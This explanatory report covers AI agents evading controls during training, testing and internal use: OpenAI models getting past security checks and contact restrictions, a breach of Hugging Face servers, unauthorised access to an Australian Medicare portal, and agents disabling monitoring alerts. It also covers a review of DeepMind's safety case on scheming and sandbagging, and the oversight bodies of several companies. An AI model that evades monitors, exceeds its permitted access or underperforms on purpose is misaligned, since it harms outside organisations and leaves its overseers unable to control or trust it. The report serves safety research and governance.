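Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, OpenAI gave it a public contest in training a small language model in as few steps as possible and told it to report its results only on the company's Slack. The model spent an hour getting around the restrictions on outside contact, then followed the contest's instructions to post results publicly. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private answers to a problem. When a security check blocked it, it deliberately evaded the check and told the user it had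 done so.

The known effects outside the company were slight. OpenAI quickly withdrew the posting, but other contestants had already seen the model's method, and six later record entries cite it. Both examples look more like tests than an employee's ordinary work, although OpenAI presents them as lessons from internal use.

Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, something its models had done poorly. It also let employees see more of what the model was doing. A new monitor follows the whole session, because a series of steps can lead to something nobody would approve even if each step looks acceptable. The monitor can pause the work and alert the employee, who decides whether to continue.

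OpenAI then replayed a small set of internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. One of the misses was a command that would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using. It did no harm because it timed out.

OpenAI has reported no serious circumvention since it restored access, and has been adjusting the safeguards to interrupt staff less often. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon saw it as a good sign for safety that the company had taken down a popular system even though this hurt its own research. thezvi was less impressed, arguing in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* that this approach works if it finds the underlying problem but leads to trouble later if the company only patches each new symptom. OpenAI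 did some of both, since the memory training addressed a cause and the monitor mainly catches symptoms.

### The Hugging Face breach

Between 10 and 13 July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company never meant to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The agents were searching outside systems for help with the test. Some noted in their reasoning that this was probably unauthorised but carried on, while others refused to take part.

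The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company. OpenAI (2026) found that the agents had used four accounts on other services without permission. Inside OpenAI, the agents could read 956 stored secrets, but the company says they did not affect its customers' data.

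Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, and investigators connected the two events the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, explains that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found they had already been cancelled.

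OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not understand why this mattered. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test.

Before the breach, OpenAI monitored models' reasoning in a significant majority of its employees' coding work, but it did not use that monitoring on this test. It also left off the protections it had developed for the long-running model, because it wanted to measure how well the models could hack. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

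OpenAI had put more protection around staff use, which counts in favour of such use. However, OpenAI found that some of the misbehaviour had grown during the research model's training. Models had sometimes been rewarded after exploiting flaws in their environment, which may have taught them to do it again. Employees who used a model trained this way would be relying on the safeguards to hold back the same tendency.

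OpenAI shut down the research model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. It now requires monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

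For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. The breach was only part of the reason, as the company was also worried about what GPT-6 Astra could do. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The new controls increase the computing power needed for some training by about 20 percent.

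### The Australian Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI's models were researching how much governments spend per person on medicines for skin conditions. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that, during training and testing, the models accessed the websites of four Australian public bodies, including a portal for Medicare statistics, in ways those bodies had not authorised. OpenAI says the models did not access any individual patient, medical or crime records. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the confirmed unauthorised access was limited to the Medicare portal and that the agents' activity on the other sites involved public information.

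OpenAI discovered the activity in mid-August while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face breach, and notified the agencies between 10 and 24 September. It has offered Australia a taskforce, which will make recommendations by the end of the year, and credits from a cyber defence fund. OpenAI has not reported a pause in response to this incident alone, though it has since tightened internet restrictions in its research systems.

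The review covers about 50 petabytes of records from training and testing and costs over half a million dollars a day. By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. It notifies an organisation when a model got past its security controls without permission or disrupted its services, but also when OpenAI is unsure whether information was meant to be public, so not every notice means a break-in. Some cases were closer to vandalism. In one, agents used a German programming wiki to exchange information, and when a moderator began deleting the pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup whose name began with ZZZ.

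OpenAI has found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face breach, but it expects to send more notices. The Medicare case is less severe but perhaps more worrying for staff use, because employees ask models to look up public statistics all the time. If a model exceeds its permissions only when someone asks it to hack, a company can avoid the problem by not asking, but it cannot avoid giving the model research tasks.

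### The training incident of 20 September

On 20 September an OpenAI research model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog post when it got around the limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. It failed to identify the person and asked for more information. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports no damage to anyone outside. Staff expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and the resulting confusion helps explain why it continued for more than two hours after OpenAI's monitoring flagged it.

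The pause after the training incident also covered internal use, which interrupted practical work. OpenAI added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the contact, and set teams of AI agents to try to escape from its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents, which researchers had given code and hints, found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI said it found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

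OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, after 11 days, on its own judgement that its protections were sufficient. It admitted that future models might find other gaps. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. They had not verified OpenAI's repairs when they published their findings on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

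### Anthropic and Meta

The Hugging Face breach led Anthropic to check its past tests. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations, in incidents going back to April. The models had been in test environments that were supposed to be sealed off, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. One model tried to get access to money without permission and uploaded malicious code to a public software repository.

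On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), posted by Rep. Lieu's office, Meta disclosed in early August that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system because an independent testing company had set up the test wrongly.

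Anthropic's case shows that a clean record means little when nobody has searched for incidents. From April until late July, the company knew of no break-ins, but it found some when it searched. Other developers that have not reviewed their old tests may also have had incidents they don't know about.

The delay before the developer knew what its models had done varied enormously.

| Incident | Stage | Outsiders affected | Delay before the developer knew | What happened next |
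|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Practical use, though the main examples resemble tests | Entrants in a public contest, with no known harm | Not stated | Limited staff access resumed with new safeguards |
| Claude models, from April | Testing | Three organisations | From April until late July for the earliest | Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and paused some training |
| Australian websites, June | Training and testing | Four public bodies | About two months | No separate pause |
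| Hugging Face, July | Testing | Hugging Face, a Modal customer and four other accounts | About nine days | OpenAI locked away the research model and paused some training |
| Outside chatbot, 20 September | Training | The chatbot's operator, with no known harm | 15 minutes | Work resumed after 11 days |

OpenAI improved between June and September because it watched training and testing more closely. But the failed automatic stop showed that a fast alert is only useful if someone can act on it.

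### Why a test gives no rate for ordinary use

Few figures on how often models misbehave include the number of attempts. One that does comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 percent. With so few runs, the true rate for that test could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 15 percent, assuming the runs were independent.

AISI's 8 percent result is not the chance that an employee's session will go wrong, because tests of this kind switch protections off to find out what a model will do without them. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the systems around it, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and supporting software. If the same reduction applied to AISI's result, 8 percent would become less than 0.1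 percent. But OpenAI measured that reduction on a different test, and there is no reason to expect it to be the same elsewhere.

The choice of tasks also matters. Before the breach, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the attack. Most of the trouble therefore arose when models kept working on problems that might have no solution. An employee can usually see that a task is stuck and end it. Clearer instructions can also help, and AISI found that they almost eliminated GPT-6 Astra's out-of-bounds behaviour.

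These differences mostly suggest that the rate is lower in ordinary use than in tests, but it could be higher in some respects. Staff may leave a model working for days, on company systems that a simulation does not reproduce, and give it less precise instructions than a tester would. A company can learn what its safeguards must be able to stop by testing a model with protections off, but to learn how often the safeguards will fail, it has to count failures while they are in use.

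### Whether staff use is safer than release

None of the known break-ins at outside organisations happened while an employee was using a model for ordinary work. People who support letting staff use such models can reasonably cite this, along with OpenAI's handling of the long-running model. The company gave a few people access, noticed the problem, paused and made changes. If it had released the model to the public first, it would have had to find the same faults across many more users, whose accounts and files it does not control.

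But OpenAI's search for past incidents has concentrated on the records of training and testing, so it was more likely to find incidents there. The company was monitoring most of its employees' coding work, but this is reassuring only if agents cannot avoid the monitoring. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), which covers a lawsuit citing these incidents, the state's attorney general notes that OpenAI reported in early October that agents deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. It is unclear from the article whether any agent did so during real work.

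The bigger gap is that no developer has published how much staff use passed without trouble. OpenAI's statement that it has seen no serious circumvention since restoring the long-running model would be much more informative if it included the number of sessions. A company that observes no serious events can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below roughly three divided by the number of similar sessions. That limit is 1 percent after 300 sessions and about one in 10,000 after 30,000. Even at the lower rate, a company that ran 10,000 sessions a week could average one serious event a week. The calculation assumes that monitors catch every serious event and that the model and its work stay much the same.

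Several break-ins have shown that models can harm outsiders before release, but they don't show whether staff use is safer or more dangerous than release. That would require comparing how often each goes wrong, and how badly. No such record exists for staff use or public use, and staff and the public ask models to do different things. The comparison would also have to include the testing that staff use and release both require, since most of the known harm occurred there.

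Developers could supply some of this without helping attackers. OpenAI was monitoring most of its employees' coding work with AI before the breach, so it could publish the number of monitored sessions, the share in which a monitor intervened, and the number of serious events that people found afterwards. A board deciding whether to let staff use a model whose safety is in doubt needs those figures at least as much as the public does.

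## What outside reviewers found in one developer's safety case

Even with good figures on staff use, a board would still have to judge the argument based on them. Outsiders can seldom try this themselves, because developers publish few detailed safety cases. One exception came in May 2025, when Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, argued that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. Eleven months later, outside reviewers published a detailed critique. If careful readers cannot tell whether such a case succeeds, a decision to accept or refuse it means very little.

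### The claim that Gemini could not scheme

Phuong and colleagues reasoned that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. The first is stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and the second is basic situational awareness, which means knowing facts about its own deployment and oversight, using them to pursue its goals, and seeking out more. They therefore needed to show only that one was missing, and they argued from tests that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one.

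The high bar for stealth comes from a comparison with employees. According to the case, ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the companies they work for, so a model watched at least as closely as staff would have to be as stealthy as those people to succeed. The case covered only internal deployment, and the developer expected it to remain valid for Gemini's immediate successors within four months.

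The company ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The stealth tests gave models tasks such as covering up their actions or swaying a person's decision unnoticed, and a few people did comparable tasks to provide a baseline. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the most demanding concealment tests and failed most of the awareness tests. The decision test supported the company's argument less, because models swayed people without being caught between 35 and 56 percent of the time.

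### Who reviewed it and how

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports a review by a team from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Six people each worked about one day a week for three months, and some had never worked on a safety case before. Phuong clarified the main claim before they started, and Google DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

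The team used Assurance 2.0, a method of handling doubts that reviewer Robin Bloomfield had helped create. Each member first read the case alone and wrote down doubts. The team then mapped the system that the case seemed to cover, listed ways it could cause severe harm, checked each step of the reasoning and weighed the tests. They also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment.

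The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it. This approach is good for finding faults but may exaggerate their importance. The reviewers acknowledge that the counter-cases argue only that the safety case has not ruled out severe harm, not that such harm will happen.

### Doubts about the reasoning

The review lists 20 defeaters, ten of which Google DeepMind had already named. The company had recognised, for example, that an AI model may act too fast for people to intervene, and that economic pressure may lead a developer to oversee AI less closely than staff. It had not resolved these doubts. The reviewers' additions mostly concern the difference between the model the company tested and the system staff would use, which also has tools, memory and a stream of information about its surroundings.

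The case also left its main terms vague. It did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers adopted their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. "Internal deployment" could mean use inside Google DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people depend on. Google cited the case in its published summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the reviewers could not tell whether the case had influenced the decision to deploy the model or was only research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if the case was only research.

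The reviewers argue against the comparison with employees by citing two accidents that did not require skilled concealment. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty software that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

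The CrowdStrike example suggests that sabotage may not need great stealth, because a deliberately harmful update would have had to pass the same checks that the faulty one passed. This weakens one reply Google DeepMind could make, that its argument is about sabotage, not mistakes. Knight Capital is a weaker example because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm.

The reviewers also object that a model might do severe harm with only one of the two abilities. A model with little awareness may get the information it needs from its instructions, and one with little stealth doesn't need to hide its actions if staff support them. The reviewers therefore want Google DeepMind to show that both abilities are missing.

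This change greatly affects how much confidence the tests can provide. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the tests give 90 percent confidence that a model lacks the stealth and 80 percent that it lacks the awareness. If scheming requires both abilities, the argument fails only if both judgements are wrong, so confidence is at least 90 percent, or 98 percent if the judgements are independent. If either ability is enough, both judgements must be right, and confidence could be as low as 70 percent. The judgements are probably not independent, because a model that did badly on purpose would mislead both sets of tests.

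### What the tests could support

For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They found better support for the narrow claims about performance than for the conclusions the company drew from them.

| Claim in the safety case | Support from the evidence, as the reviewers judged it |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming needs | Moderate |
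| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than people on those tasks | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails the awareness tasks | Moderate |
| A model that fails those tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks enough awareness to scheme | Weak |

Nine of the eleven awareness tests pose versions of the same problem, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. A model could also fail them because it gives up easily or uses its tools badly, even if it is well aware of its situation. Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the claim, and two others were weak evidence against it. The company had said that its human comparisons "should be taken with a pinch of salt".

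A model might also have done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Google DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but offered no argument against it. The reviewers object that the case therefore assumes what it is meant to establish, because a model that could hide its abilities would look the same in these tests as a model without them. They list the lack of a proof against sandbagging as one of the gaps in the case. A proof is a lot to ask for, since OpenAI could not be sure of detecting sandbagging in GPT-6 Astra more than a year later. But without some argument against it, a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

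### Risks accepted without a reason

Google DeepMind called its own defeaters important but said the case would hold in the near future. The reviewers infer that the company considered the remaining risks acceptable, and complain that it neither estimated them nor explained why they were acceptable. The company may instead have thought that the defeaters would matter only for more capable models. In either case, a reader cannot tell which doubts it knowingly accepted.

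The company also did not estimate its confidence in the main claim. Phuong and colleagues wrote in their paper's summary that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of such harm, but in their diagram of the argument they wrote that it "could not" cause severe harm. The reviewers did not give an estimate either. They think one is most useful once the logic is sound and the defeaters have been dealt with, and they judged that this case had not reached that stage.

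The review therefore gives good reasons for refusing the case as a basis for deployment, but it does not show how dangerous Gemini 2.5 Pro was. Refusing a safety case is easier than accepting one, because a single serious unanswered doubt can justify refusal. Accepting a case requires someone to judge that all the remaining doubts together are small enough, and the available methods are weakest at supporting that judgement.

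### How well confidence can be measured

Under Assurance 2.0, a case should ideally leave no credible doubt that could change its conclusion. When some doubts remain, its authors can add them up, as in the invented example at the start, but someone still has to assign a number to each one.

The reviewers judged the tests using confirmation theory, which is one way to arrive at such numbers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they start undecided about whether a model has a dangerous degree of stealth. They expect a model without it to fail a test 95 percent of the time and a model with it to fail 30 percent of the time. If the model fails, their confidence that it lacks the ability rises from 50 to 76 percent. But if they guess that a stealthy model would often fail on purpose, and so raise its expected failure rate from 30 to 80 percent, the same result raises their confidence only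 to 54 percent.

Treating overlapping tests as independent also exaggerates the evidence. In the first version of the example, one failure roughly triples the odds that the ability is missing. Treating failures on nine nearly identical tests as independent would multiply those odds by about 32,000. For these reasons, the reviewers published no numbers and reported only whether support was strong, moderate or weak. The two members who did the exercise found that it forced them to examine the evidence carefully, but that its results were not directly useful.

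Testing alone also cannot provide the assurance that other industries expect where failure could be disastrous, typically a failure probability of around one in a billion. By the same calculation as for staff sessions, showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about three billion realistic tests of an unchanged model without a failure. Engineers in those industries combine tests with knowledge of how the system works, evidence about how it was built, and experience of its use. The reviewers want AI developers to do the same, but developers know much less about how their models work internally than engineers know about a brake.

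The field also lacks agreement on how to assess such risks, which Ziosi and colleagues attribute to rapid technological change. Two competent reviewers could reasonably have different levels of confidence in the same case, but they would more easily agree that a particular doubt was unanswered.

### What the reviewers recommend

Developers should first say which decision a safety case is meant to support. The case should describe the whole system, who will use it and how people will oversee it. Developers should also identify the case's weakest parts, the evidence that would overturn its conclusion, and the changes to the model that would make it invalid. They should estimate the risk from any remaining doubt and explain why that risk is acceptable.

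The reviewers also want trusted outsiders to be able to run tests, read records of the model's behaviour and question the developer over several rounds. They want the company to be listed as the case's author instead of named employees, because people find it uncomfortable to criticise colleagues and the company is responsible for the decision. Reviewers should write down how they think the system could cause harm before they read the developer's account, so that it does not influence their thinking.

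A single round of review took about four months of one person's work, spread over three months. If it had begun the day Google DeepMind published its safety case, the case would have had only about a month of its intended validity left when the review ended. A closer exchange with the developer might have been quicker, because many of the doubts were obvious on a first reading. The reviewers say they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information, instead of taking weeks to reconstruct it.

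### Whether a customer could build on the case

In August 2026 two of the reviewers, Stephen Barrett and Robin Bloomfield, took part in a study of whether another company could use Google DeepMind's safety case in its own. A business that buys an AI model might want to rely on the developer's safety evidence, as a car maker relies on its brake supplier's. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an invented company, RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people in factories and laboratories. RobotCorp's chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots.

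RobotCorp could not rely on the case, mainly because it concerned Google's internal use and assumed Google's oversight. A customer gets the model without Google's staff and controls. The study suggests that the inability argument was really a control argument that relied on safeguards, because its requirement of top human-level stealth makes sense only if people are watching the model well.

The safety case also addressed harm on too large a scale for RobotCorp, which could not accept a loss above $10 million or a single death. The reviewers had put the threshold for severe harm in Google DeepMind's case at $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit, though Google DeepMind had never set one. The unresolved defeaters would have been a problem for any customer.

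The team then tried to write its own case. It restricted the agent to product developers, added physical limits that the robots' software cannot override, and required checks on every piece of code before it enters the product. It dropped the assumption that oversight works as well on AI as on people, because nobody had quantified it and no measurement could disprove it. Even then, the team could not justify using the agent, so it changed the decision from whether to deploy it to whether to pay for more work on the controls and the evidence.

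The new case has the same gap as the old one. Its main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Half of this allowance is for harm caused by malicious people, a quarter for the agent's mistakes and a quarter for scheming. The shares add up, but the team did not derive the target or assess its confidence that the agent meets it. The team lists this as an open defeater. Most of the evidence for the new controls does not exist yet, but the team is asking only for permission to gather it, whereas Google DeepMind claimed in its paper that its model was safe.

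The RobotCorp team wants developers to give customers a safety case for the model itself, including the conditions under which the case holds, the known ways the model can fail, and test results that customers can use in their own safety cases. The team says developers do not currently provide this.

The study's main subject is whether the people who accept a safety case understand it. It suggests testing them, for instance by having an expert plant an error in the case for them to find, or by asking them what would follow if one of the controls were unreliable. Nobody has taken these tests yet, but while designing them, team members who had helped write the RobotCorp case found parts of it that they did not understand. An executive who accepts a case after reading a summary is likely to understand less.

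### Google DeepMind's response and later models

Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply to the review. It revised its safety policy on 17 April 2026, ten days before the date on the review, so it could not have been responding to the published paper. However, the company had been able to comment on a draft.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 included only illustrative levels for misalignment, and the company did not use them to decide whether a risk was acceptable. The 2026 version adds a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness that does affect such decisions. If a model reaches it, the company will release the model or use it for high-risk internal work only if protections reduce the risk to an acceptable level, or if the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. This answers part of the criticism,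 because stealth and awareness now have a stated role in decisions, and the company also considers how a model tends to behave.

Other parts of the criticism still apply. The framework does not put a number on acceptable risk, and the company says its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. The company promises a safety case only for models that reach its higher, "critical" levels, so a model could reach the new level without one. A model that reaches no level counts as acceptable because it should lack the necessary abilities, which is the same kind of inability argument as before.

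The original case set itself a four-month limit, which ended in about September 2025. Two months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) repeated the argument for a new model. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven awareness tests and one of the four stealth tests, and the company concluded that the model had not reached the level of concern. Anyone who accepted the original reasoning could accept that conclusion. But the reviewers' objections to the tests apply equally to the new results, and a model that solves some of the tests leaves less room for error than one that fails them all.

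There is less evidence about newer Gemini models. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a commentary on Google's results, the company reported that the next version had improved in this area but was too inconsistent to reach a level, and gave no details. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found misbehaviour in about 2 to 3 percent of simulated scenarios, and noticeably more scheming-related reasoning in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5. The simulations tested the models' tendencies, while the safety case was about their capabilities. But the models sometimes correctly recognised that a scenario was a test, which is a form of situational awareness and makes a low score harder to trust.

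Barrett and colleagues expect that inability arguments will probably no longer work for the most capable models, and cite the Hugging Face breach as evidence of stealth and awareness. The breach involved OpenAI's models and does not show that Gemini has the same abilities, but Google DeepMind would still need new evidence to claim inability for a new model. If that model did well on tests of these abilities, the company would have to argue that its safeguards are good enough and describe the oversight assumed in the 2025 case.

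## Who can refuse a safety case inside and beside the company

Reviewers found serious weaknesses in Google DeepMind's safety case but had no authority to reject it. Managers at the company that built the model normally hold that authority, and they usually have reasons to want the model in use. Developers have set up committees, rules and outside assessments that might restrain those managers. The hardest test for any of these is whether it could stop a use the company wants.

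### OpenAI's committees

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, can recommend safeguards but cannot block anything itself. If it advised withholding a model from staff and the company's leadership disagreed, staff would get the model unless the board's Safety and Security Committee intervened.

In spring 2025 OpenAI put all its safety governance under the advisory group, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A spokesperson said the group's leadership rotates every year to balance experience with fresh perspectives. Rotation may keep advisers from growing too comfortable in the role, but it also gives them a reason not to oppose executives too strongly, since they will soon need another post from them.

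The board's committee has firmer power over releases. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*, a Dutch news report, says that OpenAI made it an independent committee that can delay a release until a model meets safety criteria. Its power over internal use is less clear. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its decisions at each stage, including the move to internal use, "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. The word "may" leaves open the possibility that a model reaches staff after a safety review that the advisory group never saw.

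Two OpenAI documents extend some of this to models inside the company. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, so this requirement covers GPT-6 Astra. The Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use only "in some cases", when the danger comes from a model getting around oversight.

OpenAI's board could also remove an executive who ignored its committee. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* recounts that the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but that he soon returned and regained his board seat the following March. Although that dispute was not about a safety case, it is still the main public test of the board's strongest power, and the board could not make its decision last.

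OpenAI's leadership has been willing to stop the company's own work. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that reach the internet, and assessed each job before letting it resume. In mid-August a significant number were still waiting for more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said the company would take as long as it needed, and "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads" (quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). The leadership deserves credit for these pauses, which held up OpenAI's own research, but we can't tell from them whether anyone else at the company could have forced a pause that the leadership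 opposed.

### Safety cases for research jobs

On 9 November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that tracks the work models do in its research systems and can stop it. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that OpenAI requires every research job in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case. As written, this is the strictest requirement OpenAI has announced, because it applies to individual jobs long before any release.

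Each job gets an identification number from Control Room and includes it in every request to a model. The software running the model then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If Control Room breaks down, the software rejects every request. A decision to stop a job therefore takes effect even if the people running the job do not cooperate.

OpenAI's rule leaves open who approves the safety case. Neither Raj nor CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* names a person or body. OpenAI's September proposal would give senior managers vetoes, but only over major training runs. Senior managers are unlikely to read a separate case for every small experiment, so presumably either one approved case covers many jobs or more junior staff approve the cases. Approval adds little if the approver reports to the manager who wants the job done.

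The approved documents may also fall short of a full safety case, which OpenAI had called a distant goal only six weeks earlier.

Once a job is running, a researcher or a monitoring system can end it. This spreads the power to stop work much more widely than the committees do, although CIOL does not make clear whether researchers can end a colleague's job or only their own. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how often anyone has used this power, or how many of the stops were false alarms. Ending one job has much less effect than refusing a use, since someone could start a similar job under the same safety case.

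The rule covers OpenAI's research systems. When employees use a model for ordinary work, the main check is the safety review before internal deployment. The role of the advisory group and the committee in that review is uncertain, as described above.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

On paper, either Anthropic's chief executive or the officer responsible for its Responsible Scaling Policy could hold back a Risk Report, but the officer works for the chief executive. The Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest to an outside veto at any of the three companies, but Anthropic needs its approval only for reports in which Anthropic itself judges that comparison with competitors played a major role.

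Approving a Risk Report is also different from approving a use. Staff could begin using a new model in the months between two reports. Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model works on its successor's capabilities does apply to a particular use, and it takes effect without anyone having to judge an argument. But Anthropic set the wait itself and can presumably shorten it.

Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 left approval to internal governance bodies, such as the company's AGI Safety Council. The 2026 version goes further on internal use than OpenAI's published rules in one respect, because it restricts high-risk internal work with a model that reaches the new level for stealth and situational awareness. The company still judges for itself whether its protections have made the risk acceptable. The council could refuse approval if it disagreed with the company's executives, but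 its members work for the company.

### The assessors OpenAI invited

Outsiders have already examined models that companies had not released. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies shared their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically rather than at each release, which suits the risks of internal use. However, METR could disclose only the non-public information that the companies approved.

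The investigation of the Hugging Face breach gave outsiders a closer look at OpenAI. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit spent two days there at first, and six in total after two more invitations, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". More time on site would be an obvious improvement.

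The arrangements OpenAI announced on 16 November provide more time. Apollo Research will have a team of six inside the company for four months, and Transluce will have six weeks from early December. The four organisations have quite different tasks.

| Assessor | What it will examine | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI chooses which staff it can speak to |
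| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

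METR will choose its own priorities within the training run and can run its own experiments on versions of the model saved during it. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a broader study of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope. Goodfire's role looks more like technical help, and thezvi compares it to contract work. thezvi also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

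Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the terms of the pilot. Transluce will see a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, along with selected tests, records of past training and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs.

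OpenAI can ask Apollo and Transluce to remove confidential information from their reports, and both may explain how the cuts affected their conclusions. Apollo's terms do not let OpenAI cut a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, but readers would not know what the unconfirmed point was.

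OpenAI had set out its expectations for outside assessors in September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that these expectations included time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay is normal for security flaws, since early publication would help attackers. It makes less sense for a finding that a safety argument is weak, because staff already using the model would want to know at once.

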